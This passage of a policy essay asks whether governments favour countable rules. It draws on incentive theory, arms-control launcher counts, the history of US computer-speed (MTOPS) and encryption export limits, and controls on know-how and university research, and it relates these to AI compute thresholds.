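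But the argument supports rules in general, and a rule need not rely on a single number. Kaplow separates how complex a law should be from whether its content should be settled in advance. A legislature could write a rule based on a model's training compute, abilities and number of users together. This would take more work to write and apply, but it might include fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones. A standard also differs from a diffuse lever, because a company may have to pay damages for breaching a duty of reasonable care, but nobody can sue it for having a mediocre research culture.

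### Two tasks and one reward

Rewarding the countable part of a job can damage the rest of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a model in which an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can't measure all of them. In their example, standardised tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect those.

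In the model, the worker decides how much effort to give each task, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Economists already knew that a bonus makes people work harder and exposes them to risk, since luck affects measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that a bonus influences how workers divide their attention among tasks.

In a simpler example, a worker divides ten units of effort between two tasks. If the worker spends *a* units on one and *b* on the other, the employer gets a benefit of 2√*a* + 2√*b*, so each further unit spent on a task adds less than the one before. An even split yields 2√5 + 2√5, or 8.94. If the employer can measure only the first task and pays a bonus for it, the worker puts all ten units there, and the benefit falls to 2√10, or 6.32, which is 29% less for the same effort.

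Suppose the employer drops the bonus and pays a fixed wage. The worker does only seven units, but no longer has a reason to prefer either task and is happy to split the time evenly. The benefit is 2√3.5 + 2√3.5, or 7.48, so the employer does better with the weak incentive than the strong one even though the worker does less. This remains true as long as the worker does more than five units, half of what the bonus would produce.

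This works only if people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they do, because many people like working, up to a point. They also prove that if the whole job is worthless when the worker ignores the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

In less extreme cases, the model gives a formula for the best bonus, α, when the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2:

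α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how quickly the worker's burden grows, and C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, the employer subtracts the value of the neglected work, so the best bonus shrinks and may fall below zero. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

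The critics' claim that countable levers crowd out diffuse ones amounts to saying that C₁₂ is positive for governments, but the formula doesn't determine its sign.

Businesses seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which franchise some restaurants and run others themselves. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee benefits from the restaurant's long-term value and so has reason to protect it, whereas a manager on a large sales bonus might neglect it. American law, by contrast, requires government agencies to report on their performance in quantifiable form. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic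 Performance* argues that the push to meet targets can make agencies perform worse.

Dividing the tasks is an alternative to weakening the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first. By analogy, a government could have one agency enforce chip limits and another, judged differently, work with laboratories on their safety practices. That would reduce the neglect of safety practices without removing any limits.

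The model supports the critics only in part, however. It shows that rewarding only what can be measured is often a mistake, but a sensible employer in the model avoids that mistake. Holmstrom and Milgrom even argue that rigid bureaucratic rules may be a good response to the difficulty of measuring performance, because an employer who can't reward good work can at least forbid distractions. The model therefore doesn't explain why governments would keep neglecting unmeasured work. That requires another explanation, such as Mayhew's account of voters or Porter's account of hostile hearings.

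### Lobbying and bargaining

Interest groups are one possible explanation. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A company that stands to gain a billion dollars from a subsidy will hire lobbyists, but the taxpayers who each contribute a few dollars will not, because each would rather let somebody else do it.

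Chip subsidies fit this theory, but limits on chip exports do not. The limits cost a few chip makers a great deal, while the security they are supposed to provide is spread over the whole population. Olson's logic predicts that the chip makers would lobby against the limits and win, but the limits passed despite their lobbying.

The theory can explain this with some additions. The executive branch could tighten export controls under existing law, so companies had no bill to block in Congress. Wilson also described what he called entrepreneurial politics, in which a determined advocate wins public support for a measure that imposes heavy costs on a few. Officials concerned with national security could have been those advocates. But once we add enough determined advocates, the theory no longer predicts much. It also doesn't distinguish countable levers from diffuse ones, because the same unorganised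 public would benefit from a compute threshold and from a safer research culture.

Numbers are also politically useful because they are easy to bargain over. Legislators who want thresholds of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP can settle on 10^26, and each side can tell its supporters exactly what it gained. A disagreement about what makes a research culture healthy has no such midpoint. If this is right, numbers will be especially common in treaties and other texts that need many parties' consent. Some of them will reflect the parties' bargaining strength more than the danger, and companies will keep pressing to change them, as chip makers have.

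### The case for countable rules

The best argument for countable rules is that they make it harder for regulators to abuse their power. A regulator that can close a laboratory for a poor safety culture can use that as a pretext to close one that has criticised the government, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. If the rule is a number, the company and its rivals can check the regulator's decision by doing the calculation themselves.

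Porter makes a similar point about income tax. He grants that wise officials who told each citizen what it would be fair to pay might do a better job than a tax code. But people in different places would pay very different amounts, and everyone would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power. *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an American Interest essay that criticises the demand to measure everything, concedes that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise.

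Rivals make a numerical limit easier to enforce. A company that obeys a costly limit has good reason to report a competitor that doesn't, and its complaint is more convincing if the breach can be measured. The same is true of countries, which seldom trust each other's stated intentions.

Courts can also apply a number without much expertise, but they may still overturn a precise rule. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit of one part per million for benzene, which causes leukaemia. Inspectors could measure benzene well enough, but the safety agency had not first shown that the existing limit of ten parts per million left workers at significant risk. A legislature that writes the number into the law itself, as California's did, faces less of this difficulty, but then only the legislature can change the number.

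A numerical limit doesn't remove discretion altogether, because somebody chooses the number and somebody may grant exemptions. It mainly moves discretion from the inspector, who decides case by case, to the person who sets the limit in public. That is fairer, but it doesn't ensure that the limit is on the right thing.

### Counting missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1972, when they agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. Neither trusted the other, and the Soviet Union would not allow foreign inspectors on its territory. But satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. The two governments therefore limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

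This was an excellent rule by the standards of the defence, because each side could check the other's compliance without inspectors or trust. It also had some effect, since the Soviet Union had been building hundreds of new silos and the agreement froze their number.

But a satellite could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could hit separate targets. By 1975 it had 550 of these missiles, with 1,650 warheads, but they counted as only 550 launchers under the agreement. The Soviet Union followed with missiles of its own, including the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads. Both countries could thus destroy many more targets without adding launchers.

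Difficulties in counting narrowed the negotiators' choices, but both governments also wanted missiles with multiple warheads. American engineers had been working on them since the 1960s, partly to overwhelm missile defences, so the launcher limit did not create them, although it made them a more attractive way to expand. The negotiators could also have banned testing them. Each country could observe and count the other's missile tests, and a test ban would have made it hard to deploy multiple warheads with confidence. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban that included testing but tied it to on-site inspection, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets proposed a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up, and many in Washington wanted to keep the American lead.

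Later agreements improved the count. A treaty signed in 1979, which never formally took effect, treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads directly and allowed inspectors to check. Negotiators were therefore able to correct what they counted, but this took nineteen years, during which the two countries built thousands more warheads.

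### Telling bias from good sense

We would expect a compute threshold from a legislator who wants an easy compromise, an official who expects a lawsuit, or a careful drafter who has read Kaplow, so we can't learn which of them wrote the law by looking at more thresholds. We need cases in which good sense and bias would lead to different choices.

It is hard to find a clear case in which officials passed over a diffuse policy lever that would have done more for the same effort, partly because governments seldom collect comparable evidence on such levers. A bias toward what can be counted might itself explain why that evidence is missing, but assuming so would be circular.

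Budgets offer an easier way to test whether officials favour countable levers because they are enforceable. If so, the preference should be much weaker when officials are handing out money, because a fellowship programme, unlike a limit on chips, mostly doesn't have to withstand smuggling and legal challenges. The gap between facilities and education in the National Science Foundation's budget is weak evidence that the preference persists, but partisanship makes the gap hard to interpret. Comparing buildings with training programmes that neither party opposes would be better, but buildings are also easier to audit, so a small difference would prove little.

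If legislators favour visible projects because they want credit, as Mayhew argues, they should do so most strongly in decisions that voters will hear about. Mayhew's explanation is probably wrong if they favour such projects just as strongly in obscure or classified programmes.

Finally, officials' motives may show in how they respond when a number no longer tracks the danger. Officials who chose it as the best available proxy should want to change or drop it, while those who chose it for protection or credit have much less reason to, because an outdated limit still looks strict. Slow revision doesn't prove bias, since officials may disagree about the evidence or lack the votes. But if they knew a limit no longer worked, could easily have changed it, and kept it anyway, good sense would be a poor explanation. American officials repeatedly revised limits on the speed of exported computers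 as ordinary machines caught up with them, which left a record long enough to check.

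## Limits on the speed of exported computers

The American limits on exported computers grew out of a Cold War embargo. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Their officials met in Paris to agree on a list of restricted goods, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was never based on a treaty, and its members disbanded it in 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, describes its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, as far looser. Wassenaar's members keep a common list, but each decides for itself what to sell, and the arrangement names no country as a target.

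That left the US government to decide largely for itself which computers China and Russia could buy. It decided by speed.

### Rating a computer

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A manufacturer calculated how many operations each processor could complete in a second if nothing held it up, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a single 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III processor at 1,283 MTOPS. Each additional processor added about 1,100, so a computer with eight was rated at 8,983.

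The rating didn't require switching the computer on, so it was easy to check. But it left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory, which often determines how fast a computer does real work.

The ratings also went out of date quickly. Until early 1994 the United States officially classed a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). Four years later, an ordinary personal computer with a Pentium II processor was rated at 408 MTOPS.

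According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996. The 28 countries in tier 1, mostly in Western Europe, could buy any computer without a licence. The 106 in tier 2, such as South Korea and Brazil, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Their civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and their military buyers and weapons programmes needed one above 2,000. Tier 4 countries, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost no computers.

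The double limit for tier 3 worked only if the seller knew who the customer was. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, and some officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to tell. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

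### A threshold that kept moving

Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for 1998. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials had ten days to object. The act also made the President justify every change to the threshold in a report to Congress. Each report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security.

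The President changed the threshold five times in the next four years.

| Announced | Licence needed for military buyers in tier 3 above | Licence needed for civilian buyers in tier 3 above |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

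Over six years, the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military buyers. Officials based each new limit on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000, for example, they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they chose a limit of 28,000.

The administration raised the threshold because it thought it could no longer control the computers below it. It did not claim that the newly freed computers were harmless. The President's 1999 report, as GAO summarised it, concluded that no limit was low enough to exclude significant military uses. The threshold therefore reflected what officials believed they could enforce much more than it reflected danger, as we would expect if they valued countable rules for being enforceable.

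A computer's speed only partly indicated how dangerous it was. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO describes, found that a fast computer's value to a nuclear weapons programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from past tests. A new nuclear state with a simple design could manage with personal computers. But India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests of May 1998, so those machines became more dangerous in the two countries' hands with no change in speed rating.

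### Seventy thousand MTOPS from ordinary parts

The limits applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get round them by purchasing many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, and linking them into a cluster to share the work on a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such clusters as high performance computers, but a customs officer would never see one, because the buyer assembles it after the computers arrive.

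In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because people had already built clusters of linked computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the threshold that the President had set in August. A committee that advised the Commerce Department had already reported the figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had confirmed it in February 2000. Livermore estimated that linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

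GAO also reported that government experts and computer companies both considered MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. The rating depended mostly on a processor's clock speed. It left out memory and the connections inside the machine, which mattered more in newer designs. At a meeting three years earlier, officials, companies and academics had still considered MTOPS usable for a single processor, but had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

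Clusters made the error worse, because multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers leaves out the time they spend dividing up the work and exchanging results. The figure of 70,000 leaves out this time too, so it is only a rough guide to what a cluster could do.

Finding a better number proved difficult. GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system, most of which did not address clusters. Officials could have counted processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could have timed each computer on a standard test program, but designers could then have built machines to get round the test. Controlling the switches and cards that link computers would have addressed clusters directly. But this would have worked only if all such equipment came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce American controls, and factories around the world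 were making it.

The reports that Congress had demanded were also thin. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report of August 2000 mentioned 22. The study's researchers had asked the national security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and for what, but "received few answers". The government could rate any computer precisely but knew little about who might use it. Critics of policies based on countable measures describe this kind of neglect, though intelligence about foreign weapons designers is hard to collect and might have been just as scarce without MTOPS.

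### The dispute over 190,000

In January 2002 the Bush administration more than doubled the threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It argued that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000, would be widely available early that year. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as makers of such servers. Only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

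The Commerce Department began its review after a letter from a coalition of computer companies, and it relied largely on what the industry told it rather than investigating the market independently. American companies had little to lose by waiting, since in 2001 the department received only 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. Computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98% of the American military's own computing needs.

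The Commerce Department replied by quoting GAO's own 2000 report, which had found that clusters already made the controls ineffective. If so, Commerce argued, the higher threshold would make little difference. The State Department accepted that the President's analysis had gaps but maintained that nobody could control fast computers effectively any more. GAO answered that clusters were slower and took more effort than a single fast computer, which buyers could now purchase legally.

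GAO was right about the market and the missing analysis. Whether the increase did any harm depends on how much difficulty foreign buyers had with clusters, and two parts of the Defense Department disagreed about that. Its science and technology office thought foreign buyers could already build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, while its intelligence agency thought they still faced significant obstacles.

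### What the limits may have achieved

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software that automatically scheduled hundreds of separate jobs and moved data among the computers, their disks and the archive, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do this by hand. Some problems could not be split up at all, and others, such as those that arise in battle, needed answers too quickly for a cluster. The limits may therefore have continued to slow foreign weapons programmes and tie up their staff even after clusters exceeded the permitted speed. Livermore's analysts doubted that the extra work would hold back India or China, where skilled labour was cheap and plentiful.

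The government also partly intended the threshold to rise. The policy was meant to keep the fastest computers from potential adversaries while letting American companies sell the rest. If the threshold had stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, it would have covered computers with a single Motorola or AMD processor by late 1999. A Stanford University team commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments in 1995 argued that trying to control such common machines would be expensive and would discredit export controls in general. GAO complained that the team never calculated the expense.

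Raising the threshold reduced the paperwork. In the 1995 fiscal year, before the four tiers, the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers and denied one. In 1997 it approved 42 and denied six, and exporters withdrew the other 77 applications. Denials rose from 0.3% to 12.5% of decisions. That is consistent with officials concentrating on riskier sales, although six denials are too few to prove it. The high approval rates do not show that licensing was pointless, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply.

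### Replacing the unit

The United States dropped MTOPS in April 2006, more than five years after GAO had reported that experts considered it invalid. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of floating-point operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives different weights to two kinds of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, were typical of specialised supercomputers and had more military value. Their peak speed counts at 0.9, and that of other processors at 0.3:

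rating = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The new threshold was 0.75, which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second. A computer with ordinary processors could run three times as fast, at 2.5 trillion, before it needed a licence. The bureau acknowledged that it had taken account of the clusters China had already built when it set the threshold.

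Officials gave two reasons for the five-year delay in dropping MTOPS. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that the 1998 act required it to use MTOPS and that only Congress could change this. The State Department said that America's partners in Wassenaar would not accept a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed. Yet the partners accepted such a measure in December 2005, and the executive branch adopted it while the act's reporting duty was still in force. The obstacles may have been smaller than the departments claimed.

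The threshold itself has a better record. Officials raised it often and never lowered it, though leaving it alone would have looked stricter. Congress did worse. It demanded a full justification for each increase, and GAO told it in 2000, 2002 and 2006 that the President had not provided one, but the increases went ahead. Officials had adopted a better unit by 2006, but in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not determine why they had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they had considered.

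### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

Philip Hanson wrote what *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the authoritative study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. He concluded that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

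The Soviets still obtained a great deal of foreign technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal it. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, much quieter propellers, which the Soviets had made with milling machines from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. The Defense Department calculated from a defector's documents that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The mid-1970s figure is well above Mountain's estimate, which gives some idea of how uncertain these numbers are.

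CoCom's effect is hard to isolate because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it did obtain. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. A country with such factories would have lagged behind the West even without an embargo, and there is no Soviet Union without an embargo to compare it with. Defectors and investigators can document the machines that reached Soviet factories, but nobody has a list of the weapons that Soviet engineers failed to build because they lacked a machine. Some American officials had doubts about controlling goods at all, and by 1976 a Pentagon report recommended controlling know-how instead.

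### Counting bits

American export limits on encryption from the same period used a much better proxy, the length of the key. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion keys. The government cared about how much calculation its spies would need to read a message, and key length measured that almost exactly.

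The limit on key length failed anyway. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers, so criminals could do the same. Foreign programmers could write stronger software, and their governments had little reason to stop them. The United States raised the limit to 56 bits and then, in January 2000, dropped it for most commercial products. Many websites kept supporting the weak export encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick browsers into using it.

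MTOPS was a poor measure of computer performance, though fast computers were at first fairly scarce. Encryption had a good measure in key length, but anyone with a textbook could write encryption software, and an accurate measure does not help much if the government cannot restrict what is being measured.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers train their largest models on clusters, so a speed limit on single chips has the same weakness as a speed limit on single computers. A buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them, though the cluster will use somewhat more electricity and be less efficient. Thresholds for training compute avoid this problem because they apply to the total calculations of all the chips in the cluster. But they bind only developers whom a government can reach, and a customs officer can't apply them to a crate of chips.

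Any fixed speed limit will also need frequent revision as ordinary hardware improves. American officials have found this again with the chip limits they introduced in 2022. The history of MTOPS suggests that legislators should be wary of writing a unit into law, since officials may then keep using it, or have an excuse to, long after experts have given up on it.

American companies dominated the market for fast computers in the 1990s, but they built many of them from mass-market processors that foreign buyers could get almost anywhere. Today a few companies design the leading AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. GAO's condition for controlling the equipment that links computers was that every source be in the United States or a cooperating country. AI chips come much closer to meeting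 that condition than network switches ever did.

Tighter controls on supply may also delay China less than they would have delayed the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are both obtaining banned technology and innovating with it, which Soviet factories seldom managed, and that America's allies have more trade to lose than they did under CoCom.

Better hardware brings more developers under a domestic threshold, whereas more of the dangerous machines escaped control when ordinary computers caught up with an export limit. When 10^25 FLOP becomes cheap, more developers will cross the European Union's threshold and take on its duties, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. They will have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, as the computer companies did in 2001, and officials will have to find out for themselves whether the models below it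 are safe.

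## The attempt to control know-how instead of products

The 1976 report that recommended controlling know-how came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. It is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. Engineers and executives from Boeing, General Electric, Intel and other companies worked on it alongside government officials. They split into four groups to study airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors.

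According to the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), all four groups concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how was vital to American technological superiority and that everything else was secondary. In semiconductors the crucial know-how lay mainly in manufacturing, and in jet engines mainly in design and development. The groups studying airframes and instruments thought that know-how belonged to whole organisations rather than individuals, and used phrases such as "corporate memory".

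### Exports that teach

The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and making a whole range of products, especially if the seller also teaches the buyer;
- "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine a buyer still needs to complete a production line;
- products that come with extensive instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them, as computers and jet engines often did.

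A country that learns to make a product, instead of only buying it, can go on to make better ones, and the seller can't take that knowledge back. The task force therefore did not trust a buyer's promise to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

It also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. The more actively the seller took part, the more the buyer learned.

| How much know-how the buyer gains | Examples |
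|---|---|
| A great deal | A factory that the seller builds and hands over ready to run; a licence with extensive teaching; a joint venture |
| A moderate amount | Consulting; engineering documents |
| Little | A product without operating or maintenance data; sales literature; a trade exhibit |

The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it. Officials could therefore stop controlling most products and judge the rest by what each enabled a buyer to do. Some undesirable technology would get through, but officials would have more time for the few dangerous deals. In 1976 they were receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, and seemed to give a product sale the same priority as a deal to teach manufacturing. The task force called this emphasis "inverse to the need".

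Computers fitted the theory less well, because buyers can learn a good deal from some products without the seller's help. The task force conceded that the mere presence of a large computer gave Soviet programmers and managers experience they could later use for military work.

The task force based its conclusions on its members' experience, not on measurements of what the Soviets had gained, and it admitted that its ranking was arbitrary. Many members worked for companies that would profit from freer product sales, although those companies stood to lose some sales of factories and licences. According to a review in Phenomenal World, the Pentagon, whose budget had shrunk after the Vietnam War, wanted more authority over exports. These interests don't make the conclusions wrong, and four groups from quite different industries had agreed on them.

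### Writing know-how down

Congress adopted the idea in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It told the Secretary of Defense to list militarily critical technologies, with primary emphasis on the task force's three kinds of export, which Congress copied almost word for word. But Congress also wanted the list to be "sufficiently specific to guide the determinations of any official" who handled export licences, and to become part of the existing list of controlled goods and technology.

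Know-how is hard to control with a list. If a team's skill lies in thousands of small decisions that its members can't fully describe, nobody can put it on a list. A list that did describe the skill well might teach it to foreign readers. The Pentagon classified part of the Militarily Critical Technologies List, so some of the exporters the list was meant to guide couldn't read that part.

By 1982 the list was about 700 pages long and ranged from specific hardware to generic descriptions of technologies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) reported that the effort was "far from being fulfilled" and unlikely to be useful soon. Officials had not freed most products from control either. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) found that officials carefully examined fewer than one in 17 licence applications,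 and that there was little justification for licensing most low-technology products.

In 2006, GAO's *Defense Technologies* found that the list rarely informed export decisions. The Pentagon responded by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million a year. In 2008 it ordered updates every two years instead of every four, and asked for objective criteria that would give repeatable results. By then the list had 20 sections and more than 500 data sheets, and expert groups set the technical values at which each technology became critical.

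The revival was brief. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that in 2011 the Pentagon cut the funding to about $1.5 million, stopped the updates and disbanded the expert groups. Commerce and State Department officials said this had not hindered their work on export licences. The Pentagon office that advises on licences had 50 engineers of its own and an informal network of experts, who knew more about fast-moving technologies than they could learn from a reference book. An official from the list programme objected that informal advice left no proper record and might be inconsistent from case to case.

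Licensing officials were thus still thinking about know-how, but they had stopped using a written description of it and relied on the know-how of their own engineers. Officials who protect weapons against tampering did consult the list, as did investigators of industrial espionage, who were content with its broad descriptions.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) judged the list ineffective. The Pentagon had asked in 2015 to be released from its legal duty to keep the list, but the Commerce Department did not support the request, and the duty remained. Officials instead used the government's two main export control lists, one for weapons and one for goods with both civilian and military uses. A reform then under way was meant to describe the items on these lists by measurable qualities such as speed and wavelength, in units such as hertz and horsepower.

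Those lists cover technology as well as goods, but they mostly define technology as whatever someone needs to develop, make or use a listed item. Officials therefore start with the product and work back to the know-how, although Bucy's task force had wanted them to start with the know-how.

### The dispute with universities

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration also tried to stop the Soviet Union from learning from American scientists. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) traces the resulting dispute to the Bucy report. The task force behind that report had wanted closer monitoring of scientific exchanges and of the training of Communist countries' citizens at American institutes. But it had also concluded that manufacturing know-how mattered far more than applied research, and that people learned little from information that was already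 public.

The Pentagon's own evidence about conferences was modest. *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a 1986 article in the MRS Bulletin, reports that, according to the Pentagon, the Soviets estimated that data from about 35 conferences had saved military projects roughly 100 person-years of work, a small amount for a superpower's military research.

Officials nonetheless extended their controls well beyond factories. William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Congress that officials had repeatedly interfered with open conferences, held back hundreds of papers and pressed universities to watch foreign students. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, Carey also said that intimidation was leading some of the best scientists to stop discussing their work at conferences. The presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies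 told the Defense Secretary that they would not sponsor sessions with restricted access.

A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, had already examined the problem. The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that the Soviets had acquired a substantial amount of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

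- the technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to use;
- it has direct military applications, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or every other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

Where research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would have let the government bar citizens of certain countries from the project and given officials 60 days to request changes to a paper. The university would still have had the right to publish.

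The panel agreed with Bucy's task force that know-how was worth protecting, and was especially concerned about what a visitor gains from a long stint on a research project. But it doubited that universities could monitor the movement of people and information, and warned that controls could slow American science. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, and urged the Pentagon to shorten its list of critical technologies drastically.

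President Reagan largely accepted the case for openness in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) directed that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of such research when it was federally funded, agencies were to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. The directive defined fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. That definition excluded industrial design and production, the know-how that Bucy's task force had most wanted to protect.

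The directive also made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, and critics soon warned of loopholes. But it has lasted, and the First Amendment Coalition describes two later Pentagon memos that reaffirmed it, one from 2008.

Officials still had to decide which research was fundamental. A security official at the Energy Department thought at least ten definitions were circulating there. The Air Force used budget codes instead. It left unclassified university work open if the contract was for basic research (code 6.1) or exploratory development (code 6.2). In industry it did the same for 6.1, but checked 6.2 projects case by case against the critical technologies list. A budget code is a poor guide to what a project will discover, but it let researchers know how their work would be treated before they signed a contract.

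### Controls on people

Under American export rules, telling a foreign national about a controlled technology counts as an export wherever the conversation takes place, including inside the United States. Under the arms export rules (archived by EPIC), training a foreigner to design or repair a weapon is a "defense service", even on American soil. In *Roundtable XXIV-8*, a set of reviews of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls, Epstein, Link and colleagues (2022) remark on how many university staff now work on complying with such rules.

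The reviews also describe how a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by Loral, a Californian company, crashed after lift-off in 1996. Loral had permission for the launch, but its engineers then worked closely with the Chinese to find out why the rocket had crashed. American authorities charged that this was an illegal defence service, because the advice could improve Chinese missiles. Loral settled for $20 million. Although the alleged offence was giving advice, Congress responded by reclassifying all satellites as munitions.

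In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring American citizens and permanent residents, even those living in China, to get a licence before supporting China's more advanced chip plants. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), an essay by Krige and Daniels in Issues in Science and Technology, presents the rule as a recognition that skilled people carry know-how that equipment and documents don't contain.

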